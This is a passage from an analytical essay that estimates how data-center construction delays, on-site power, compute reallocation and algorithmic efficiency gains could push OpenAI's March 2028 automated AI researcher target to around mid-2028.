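Four steps link compute to time horizons. Growth here is measured on a log scale, so halving it turns a fourfold yearly increase into a twofold one.

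1. By the first equation, the growth of Y equals ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when the growth of A is λ/β times the growth of E. At recent rates, algorithms get halfway to that steady pace within months.
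3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, both grow as fast as the total. The growth of Y is then ε × (1 + λ/β) × the growth of total research compute.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That is possible in this model only if ε was constant, so growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, the multiplier in the third step is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89, so time horizons grow almost as fast as compute.

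### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families that come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated others from benchmark scores.

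A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left in the 30 data points after allowing each combination of model and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the big ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

The authors don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. It also tests only the first equation. The forecast depends just as much on algorithms improving in step with experimental compute, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether that happens.

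### How long the modeled delays are

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, to estimate future compute. On that path, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

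The third delay formula shows why the second figure is larger. AI systems reach 80% reliability on a given length of task later than 50% reliability, so more of the progress towards 80% has to happen after the slowdown. By the same formula, if the 50% milestone was originally due one to two years after growth slowed, a four-year delay means that growth fell to roughly a fifth to a third of its earlier rate.

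The delays get longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute rises, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. This assumption fitted their data slightly better.

None of this delays OpenAI's March 2028 target much, because the slowdown starts around 2028, after almost all of the growth OpenAI needs.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

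Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI also predicted a slowdown, but derived it from lead times instead of a company's budget. They estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases. If each adds about a year of lead time, a single shift would delay the cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho estimate a five-year delay because the delays accumulate. They expect investors to expand in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next, so a longer lead time postpones every later stage. Reaching $1 trillion in 2035 would mean growth of about 1.5 times a year, well below 2.2.

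OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. One year above the trend weakens the case for applying the slowdown to a target in early 2028, though it doesn't refute a prediction about 2035.

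We can also expect growth to slow as OpenAI and Anthropic take up more of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), they have been able to outgrow the industry because they started with a small share. If the two companies together had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. If their growth fell from 4x to 3x a year, a target two years away would take about six months longer to reach.

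### How well do the model's assumptions hold up?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than labor, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without needing more hardware. They also test a version in which human researchers contribute to progress, using the growth of OpenAI's staff by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

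AI labor could change the result more, because it is growing much faster than staff numbers. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June their total running time was still less than the staff's working time. If agents made total research labor grow fourfold a year, and compute was also growing fourfold, then under the paper's parameters halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a third.

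But agents also run on compute, so a chip shortage would limit this new labor. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Late data centers would therefore probably still delay progress even with AI researchers, though by less than the model implies.

The spending forecast is out of date because Altman's plan for about 30 GW came a month after The Information's report. An investor memo in April 2026 gave 2030 as the date for reaching it. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an example of what OpenAI's internal forecast for that year could mean. Going from 12 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030 requires capacity to grow only 1.36 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year in 2024 and 2025. If chips keep improving as they did in those years, compute would grow about 1.8 times a year.

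Under the newer plan, compute growth therefore still slows after 2027, but less sharply. If growth falls from 4x to 1.8x a year, a milestone originally due one to two years after the slowdown slips by 1.4 to 2.7 years. This range is a better guide than the four years in the original forecast.

Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend behind the model. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. If the model is right, compute growth must have sped up as well.

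A doubling time of seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year, and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is faster growth of about 4.1 times a year. In the model, this faster growth would only shorten the doubling time from seven months to about six.

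Even six months may be too high. Epoch AI's alternative estimates, based on cloud spending instead of power, imply that compute grew only 3.2 times in 2025, no faster than the old trend. These totals also include the compute that runs OpenAI's products. Research took a smaller share in 2025 than in 2024, so research compute grew more slowly than the total. Most of the speedup probably came from something other than more compute, though the comparison isn't exact because METR's trend includes models from other companies.

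It is therefore risky to assume that a construction delay will delay a capability by the same amount. If part of recent progress would have happened without more compute, late data centers delay only the rest. Faster progress also means that some milestones are reached before compute growth slows, so the slowdown can't delay them.

### What OpenAI is counting on

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. In the April 2026 memo, it told investors that it had identified more than 8 GW and planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A source told the newsletter that OpenAI had another 14 GW in sight.

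Reports differ on the plan for 2027. Quartz (2026) wrote that OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, which would mean about April 2027. Epoch AI understands the forecast to be for 2027 as a whole.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its 10 GW goal for the United States years before the 2029 deadline. The 10 GW must be contracted capacity, not working data centers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* reports that OpenAI contracted 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon.

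SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft covers about 7 GW. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes OpenAI's six-year contract with TensorWave, a cloud company, for 457 MW of AMD chips, and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* gives the schedule. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) gives the dates for the campuses in Ohio and Georgia.

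| Capacity | Amount | Status in late 2026 | Ready by March 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Working | Yes |
| Abilene, Texas | 0.8 GW, partly included above | Probably complete | Yes |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW | Under construction | Some buildings |
| Milam County, Texas | Over 1 GW with a smaller Ohio site | Under construction | Some buildings |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 5.1 million H100 equivalents | Under construction | Probably not |
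| TensorWave, several sites | 0.46 GW | Contracted, first access in early to mid-2027 | Yes, if on time |
| Amazon | 2 GW | Contracted | No public schedule |
| Microsoft | About 7 GW | Contracted | An unknown part |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 GW of grid power | Planned for 2028–2032 | Little or none |
| Pike County campus, Ohio | About 8 GW | Planned in stages through 2032 | Little or none |

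The biggest projects will open too late to help. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the Ohio campus 10 GW rather than the 8 GW above, probably because the larger figure includes cooling and other overhead. By either figure, most of the site will open after the target date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that Project Jupiter will reach the size listed in the table in the last quarter of 2028. The campus would then have almost three times all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

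Existing capacity, Abilene, TensorWave and Amazon add up to only about 5 GW, even if Amazon delivers everything in time. To reach 12 GW, OpenAI needs another 7 GW from Microsoft, the two unfinished Texas campuses and suppliers with no public schedule. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, names ten suppliers in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), but doesn't say how much each will provide or when. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the plan by adding up the capacity of each site.

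The November 2026 elections added some doubt, because voters in several states backed candidates who had promised to slow data-center construction. By the next morning, senior OpenAI leaders were discussing whether to reset expectations for 2027 capacity (Hindustan Times, *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*). Two days later, Friar said the expansion would go ahead (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*).

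The elections will probably affect capacity due after March 2028 more than capacity due earlier, because many approved projects can continue. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Shackelford County campus received its main power permit on 19 November, before the new governor could carry out her promise to pause such permits. The earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

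### Converting the plan into a date

The calculation needs five assumptions:

1. OpenAI plans to have 12 GW at the end of 2027. This is Epoch AI's illustration, not a figure that OpenAI has published.
2. It has 5.5 GW at the end of 2026. This is the middle of the range of 5 to 6 GW that third parties forecast in May, and it hasn't been checked against the delays since then.
3. A system finished by March 2028 depends on the compute available at the end of 2027. The three months in between are a guess, and a long training run would need more.
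4. Computing power grows 1.8 times a year after 2027, as OpenAI's plan for 2030 implies.
5. The March 2028 target needs all of the compute planned for the end of 2027. There is no direct evidence for this.

OpenAI then has to add 6.5 GW in 2027, about half the roughly 12 GW that developers had promised for the entire United States in 2026. Large data centers typically take 18 months to build, so a site due by the end of 2027 should have been under construction by mid-2026.

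| What happens to the 6.5 GW | Working at the end of 2027 | Delay | Target moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% opens on time, the rest is never built | 11.4 GW | 1 month | April 2028 |
| All of it opens four months late | 9.8 GW | 4 months | July 2028 |
| Half opens on time, the rest is never built | 8.8 GW | 6 months | September 2028 |
| All of it opens a year late | 5.5 GW | 12 months | March 2029 |

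The second and fourth rows use the first delay formula and assume that later additions are equally late. For 9.8 GW, the additions are spread evenly over 2027, so two-thirds of them are open by the end of the year. The other two rows use the second formula. In the third row, for example, OpenAI has 8.75 ÷ 12 = 73% of the planned compute, so the delay is ln(1/0.73) ÷ ln(1.8), or a little over half a year.

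The best single estimate is July 2028, because the median delay was four months among the five largest sites whose dates could be checked. A longer delay is more likely than a shorter one, because some of OpenAI's capacity for 2027 may be less far along than those sites were. The last row is also a realistic possibility, since Oracle has already moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028.

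### What if the target needs more or less compute?

The result depends more on the fifth assumption than on the other four. If an automated researcher needs 8 GW, OpenAI has enough power by the end of 2027 in every row except the last, so construction delays of a few months don't affect the target. If it needs 15 GW, OpenAI would miss its date even if every building were finished on time, because its plan doesn't provide that much power until about September 2028.

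Altman's figure of hundreds of thousands of GPUs for the research intern doesn't show whether OpenAI will have enough compute to meet its target. If he meant 300,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which each need about 2.1 kW with their supporting equipment, the intern would use about 0.63 GW. A researcher that needed ten times as much would use about 6.3 GW. That is well below the 9.8 GW in the second row but more than half of it, and OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and products in 2025. Whether it has enough might therefore depend on how it splits its compute, which it could change in a week.

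It's also unclear whether the compute is needed mainly to train the system or to run it. Pachocki based the 2028 goal on continued scaling, particularly of the compute a model uses while it works on a problem, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* lists algorithmic innovation as the other route. A company could train such a system on time and still lack the chips to run more than a few copies for days on end. OpenAI would decide whether a few copies met its target.

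A compute shortage could also make a system weaker instead of later. If time horizons double every four months and depend only on compute, a four-month delay in compute means OpenAI's March 2028 system can handle tasks half as long as planned. Since the target sets no task length, OpenAI could still announce an automated researcher on schedule.

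## What makes a lead-time discount too large?

A lead-time discount is too large if the builder can bypass the equipment queues it assumes, or if the developer can find the missing compute for a capability elsewhere. The estimate so far for OpenAI's automated AI researcher is July 2028, four months after the announced date. Allowing for ways to bypass the queues barely changes this estimate, because several of the sites it is based on already used them. OpenAI's ability to move compute between uses has a larger effect, and could bring the estimate forward to about May 2028.

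### Ways round the turbine queue

The longest waits are for heavy-duty gas turbines, the large machines that utilities buy for power plants. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas reviewed 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power and found only one that intends to use them. The others rely on equipment that arrives sooner, such as generators on trailers, turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, while a heavy-duty turbine generally takes one to two years.

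Much of this equipment uses more fuel per unit of electricity, but developers accept that because waiting costs more. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. That is about $1 million per megawatt, which a data center would earn back in roughly five weeks by Thomas's estimate.

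An order for a campus in West Virginia suggests how much time piston engines can save. The developer ordered 2 GW of them from Caterpillar in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, a wait of 8 to 19 months. The hypothetical 1 GW campus in the earlier lead-time calculation had to wait 57 months for turbines. If it used engines that arrived within 19 months, it could open in September 2029 instead of September 2031, so a discount based on the turbine queue would be two years too large.

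So far, though, most on-site power exists only on paper. Thomas gives these totals for mid-2026:

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |

The two Colossus sites account for 1.5 GW of the 2.0 GW in operation. Thomas expected the total to reach 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. His range for the end of 2027 is much wider, from 5 GW if many projects run late to 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant meets its schedule.

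Other counts are similar. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also reports 2 GW operating, though worldwide, and about 114 GW planned. It reports 7.5 GW under construction, far above Thomas's 1.1 GW, but the two may define construction differently. In his table, Thomas counts a power plant only if the plant itself is under construction. When he includes plants whose data center is under construction, he gets about 7.8 GW for 2027 alone.

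Enverus, an energy data company, expects on-site power to meet 22.5 GW of new American data-center demand from 2026 to 2030 (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). That would be about 36% of all the capacity added, but only a quarter of what Thomas found in developers' plans.

### What still holds these projects up

On-site power replaces the wait for a grid connection with a wait for permits, fuel and smaller machines. In New Jersey, Nebius agreed to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, and seven of them depend on an on-site gas plant that has struggled to get an air permit. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, was making 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and hoped to reach 2 GW by the end of the year. Project Jupiter alone needs up to 2.45 GW. The West Virginia campus needs roughly 1,000 Caterpillar engines of about 2 MW each, and nobody has run them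 on that scale at a data center.

Batteries cover the difference when a training run's power draw changes faster than a gas engine can respond, but they can't replace the engines for long. Meta's campus in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that hold 678 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 339 MW, so they would be empty after two hours at full output. Utilities are also buying batteries to help power data centers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help supply an Oracle site.

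Converting a cryptocurrency mine avoids the wait for a new grid connection, but an AI data center needs more cooling and backup power than a mine. IREN still lacked both at one of its Texas buildings in October 2026. It's unclear how much AI capacity has come from converted mines.

A developer can also open a campus in phases. At Abilene, Crusoe finished ten turbines totaling 360 MW in January 2026 so that OpenAI could start large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. A forecaster who counted no computing at Abilene until all eight buildings opened would have missed most of a year of it.

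None of this changes the July 2028 estimate much. That estimate uses the four-month median delay at five large sites, and at least three of them, Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus, rely partly on on-site gas. The median therefore already reflects much of the time that on-site power saves. The estimate also accounts for phased opening by spreading OpenAI's new capacity evenly over 2027.

On-site power could help if it goes better than it has so far, but OpenAI's plans already depend on it. Jupiter and the Shackelford County campus make up about half of the 10 GW that Thomas thinks could open in 2027 if everything goes well, and he doubts Jupiter will be complete that year. Even if every site opened on time, the estimate would only return to March 2028, so faster construction can save at most four months unless OpenAI beats its own schedule.

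### One campus, three applications

When companies file duplicate requests, the realization rate understates their chances of building a data center. In a summary quoted by the American Public Power Association, Thomas says data-center developers often pursue several projects "with the intention of only building one", but he doesn't say how often.

Suppose a developer has a tenant and enough money for one 1,000 MW campus. It applies for power in Texas, Ohio and New Mexico, and will build at whichever site gets power first. Each application independently has a 60% chance of success by the announced date.

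| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the developer have its campus on time? | 1 − 0.4³ | 94% |
| Will that campus be in Texas? | 0.94 ÷ 3 | 31% |
| What share of the requested 3,000 MW will open on time? | 940 ÷ 3,000 | 31% |

A Texas grid planner deciding whether to build a line to the site should use 31%, the chance that the developer builds there. For a forecast of the developer's total compute, the right figure is 94%, the chance that at least one of its three sites is ready on time. Using 31% would lead the forecaster to expect 310 MW from a company that will very probably have 1,000 MW. The 94% is too high if one problem, such as a transformer shortage, could delay all three sites, but the correct figure can't be lower than the 60% chance for a single site.

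Speculators widen the gap because their requests lower the realization rate without changing the well-funded developer's chance of opening its campus. If the same queue also contains seven 1,000 MW requests from developers who never build anything, the rate falls from 31% to about 9%.

Speculative equipment orders have a similar effect on backlogs, because some of the machines end up with other buyers. Fermi America, which is developing a campus in Texas, bought six unused Siemens turbines that another company had ordered. In Utah, Joule expected to have 455 MW of generating equipment by late 2026, but its buildings wouldn't be ready until 2027 and it had no tenant. A rich company could offer to buy equipment like this instead of waiting for a new order to be filled.

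However, well-funded builders also run late. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX are behind the five large sites, and the typical delay was four months. For a well-funded builder, a forecaster should therefore reduce the allowance for attrition but keep the one for slippage.

This distinction changes the estimated date for reaching the March 2028 target by about two months. A reader who halves OpenAI's planned additions for 2027, because about half of the capacity in some queue was never built, would estimate September 2028. A reader who assumes a four-month delay instead would estimate July.

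### Near dates depend on capacity that already exists

A turbine ordered today can't hold up a model that comes out next year. Suppose a developer's capacity doubles every year, and each model depends on the compute available three months before its release. The share of that compute already working today is then:

| Model due in | Share already working |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% |
| 1 year | 59% |
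| 2 years | 30% |
| 4 years | 7% |

For the model due in a year, most of the remaining 41% must come from buildings already under construction, because a large data center typically takes 18 months to build. Backlogs for new orders therefore provide almost no evidence about that model's timeline. For a model due in four years, most of the capacity is still to come and much of the equipment may not have been ordered yet, so backlogs are much better evidence.

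The March 2028 target lies between these cases. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 and plans 12 GW a year later, 46% of the planned capacity already exists, and most of the rest should be under construction. Progress on those buildings is better evidence about the target date than the wait for a new turbine. This doesn't change the July estimate, which already uses delays at sites under construction, but it means that turbines being sold out until 2030 or later is not a reason to add years to the date.

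### Moving compute between uses

The training run that produces a released model takes up only a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final training runs had a larger share at two smaller Chinese companies, with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

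OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving users that year, according to Epoch AI. Final training runs therefore made up only about 7% of its total compute spending. Their share of the actual calculations was probably higher, because experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and products in 2025, so it has a lot of product capacity it could move to research if buildings are late. If it planned to use half of its 12 GW for research at the end of 2027, research would need 6 GW. With all additions four months late, OpenAI would have only 9.8 GW in total, but it could still give research 6 GW and leave 3.8 GW for users. Users would get 37% less than planned, but still more than the 2.75 GW they would get from an even split at the end of 2026.

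A smaller change, raising the research share from 50% to 55%, would give research 5.4 GW and cut the delay from four months to about two, which would move the estimate to May 2028. If every addition were a year late, a research share of 70% would cut the delay from 12 months to about six.

The main argument against expecting this is that serving users brings in the money that pays for the data centers. The split of compute also moved towards products between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI can move compute quickly between models, as it did in August 2026 when it restricted work on Astra, but that compute stayed within research and the company lost no customers by moving it. A modest shift towards research seems more likely than one that removes the whole delay, so May is a better guess than March.

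A company can also rent compute from a rival. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI division had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s and OpenAI had 1.74 million, so even renting the entire SpaceX fleet would have increased OpenAI's compute by only about a third.

OpenAI could probably afford to rent the missing 2.2 GW. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius about $11.6 million per megawatt each year, and at that rate, four months would cost around $8.5 billion. Finding 2.2 GW that nobody else was using would be harder. Renting also adds nothing to the industry's total capacity, so it can shorten one company's delay only by leaving less for others.

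### Did GPT-5 need less compute?

Developers can also build a better model with a smaller training run. OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI hasn't published either compute figure.

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and other data (pre-training), then improve how it behaves and works through problems (post-training). New post-training methods for reasoning gave roughly the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

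This saving applies only to the final run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If final runs take 9.6% of research compute, cutting their compute by a factor of ten frees less than 9% of the total. An equally large saving in 2027 that OpenAI hadn't planned for would shorten the four-month delay by just under two months.

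Epoch doubted that OpenAI could repeat the saving. Expanding post-training took little compute because it had started at about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. If post-training grew tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggested, it would catch up with pre-training in eight months. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is good evidence that one late campus need not delay the next model, but weak evidence that OpenAI can do without the total computing capacity it has planned, so it doesn't justify moving the July estimate.

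### How fast does the need for compute fall?

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Researchers have published very different estimates of how fast this happens, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training. It uses a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of training data to estimate how much less of each a developer needs over time. It estimates that the compute needed for the same performance falls to about a third each year.

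Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Llama models whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. Within these families, each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. The best models gained another 0.297 points a year that compute didn't explain, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Results differed widely between the three families, and the full range for this factor is 1 to 50.

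The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute used to reach each level of performance among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall in that compute across levels is 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60x. These figures include post-training.

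Efficiency gains shorten a delay even if OpenAI has already counted on them, because algorithms keep improving while the company waits for its buildings. If e is the yearly efficiency gain, the earlier formula for missing compute becomes:

delay = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(G × e)

With 9.8 GW instead of 12 GW, s is 0.82, and G is 1.8 as before.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | The earlier estimate | 4 months |
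| 3x | Pre-training compute for the same performance, 2012–2023 | 1.4 months |
| 6x | Training compute for the same score on a combined scale | 1 month |
| 16x to 60x | Least compute to match a level others may already have reached | 0.5–0.7 months |

The last row is a poor guide to OpenAI's target. A company can catch up cheaply by training a small model on the output of a larger one, but only after someone has built the larger model, and nobody has built an automated AI researcher to copy.

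The other rows assume that efficiency improves at the same speed when compute is short. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Most of the smaller improvements tested saved the same proportion at every scale, and these gave a combined gain of less than 10x. If large gains appear only in large training runs, a developer without enough compute also loses some of the efficiency gains.

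Their models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards, so the results had to be extrapolated a long way to realistic sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain more easily than scale. Its author's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

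In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so late buildings slow algorithmic progress too, and most of the four-month delay remains. If algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute, the delay is about six weeks. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between, which again points to May or June 2028. This reduction can't simply be added to the one from moving compute, because both shorten the same four-month delay.

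### Can AI agents make up for missing chips?

AI companies already report large gains from using AI in their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.

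Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the real gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the public evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research because it comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

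Speeding up researchers' work also doesn't make an experiment run faster on the same chips. Suppose researchers spend half of a project writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for experiments. If agents make that work four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 62.5% of the original time. Research is then 1.6 times as fast, and faster agents could at most double its original speed, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

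There is good evidence that experiments remain a large part of the work. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers need big experiments to find out which to keep. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but adds that its compute had also grown significantly. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and lists chip production and electricity among the things that could stall progress.

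In an optimistic case, research that is 1.6 times as fast would raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3x to about 5.8x. If that rate held from the start of 2027 until March 2028 and OpenAI hadn't planned for it, algorithms would by then be about 2.3 times as efficient as planned. The 9.8 GW would then do the work of about 22 GW, and OpenAI would reach its target around December 2027.

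But OpenAI probably did plan for faster research, since it kept the March 2028 date when it announced in September 2026 that it had reached its research intern goal. If so, the higher rate only helps OpenAI catch up after its buildings are late. In the formula, going from 3x to 5.8x shortens the delay from 1.4 months to 1 month.

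## What makes a lead-time discount too small?

The July 2028 estimate uses a median delay of four months, taken from five sites that were already well under construction. A median doesn't show how late the worst projects run, and some of the sites OpenAI needs next have newer builders or lack permits. The estimate also covers only the time until power is available, not the time needed to install the chips and decide that it is safe to train on them. Most of the causes below would each move the date one to three months later. They overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay.

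### A few projects run extremely late

A few very late projects pull the average delay well above the median. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, covers 274 hydroelectric dams. The median dam took 27% longer than planned, but the average overrun was 42%, and the worst dam took five times as long as planned. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also compared dams with other kinds of construction, and the last column below applies each average to a data center that should take 18 months.

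| Project type | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late | Delay on an 18-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% | 12 months |
| Rail | 48% | 80% | 9 months |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% | 8 months |
| Gas, coal and oil power plants | 36% | 76% | 6 months |
| Bridges | 23% | 74% | 4 months |
| Tunnels | 22% | 50% | 4 months |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% | 4 months |
| Roads | 20% | 71% | 4 months |
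| Power lines | 8% | 12% | 1 month |
| Solar power | 0% | 22% | None |

Data centers don't fit into just one row. Their halls repeat a standard design, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that fast, modular projects perform best. But a campus with its own gas plant also depends on a project from the fourth row, which suggests a delay of about six months. The dam data give a similar figure, because the average overrun for dams was 1.56 times the median, and 1.56 × 4 months is 6.2 months.

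Adding an average delay of six months to OpenAI's target gives September 2028. July is still better for someone who wants a date that OpenAI is as likely to beat as to miss. September suits someone whose costs rise with every month of delay, because the average gives weight to very long delays.

The five AI sites already show how a median can hide these cases. Their delays averaged about 4.4 months by late November 2026. If the two sites still below 1 GW each need another six months, the average rises to 6.8 months while the median stays at four months.

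Extreme delays are also common enough to plan for. About 6% of the dams overran their schedules by 127% or more, which would add almost two years to an 18-month build. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that one in five nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. Flyvbjerg and Budzier attribute most such cases to several problems at once rather than a single catastrophe.

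A lead-time discount may be too small because a problem in one part of a project can spread to others. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) examined 5,392 computing projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and found many small cost overruns and a few enormous ones. Delays followed the same pattern in the projects for which they had schedules. Their computer simulation produced this pattern when a fault in one component spread to others that depended on it. A data center's cooling, power, chips and network depend on each other in a similar way.

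Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes Flyvbjerg's finding that about 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, and that their overruns averaged 447%. Those projects alone add 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the average overrun for all IT projects. These are cost overruns, so they can't be converted into months, but they show that a typical project's overrun is a poor guide to the average.

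### Delays often come together

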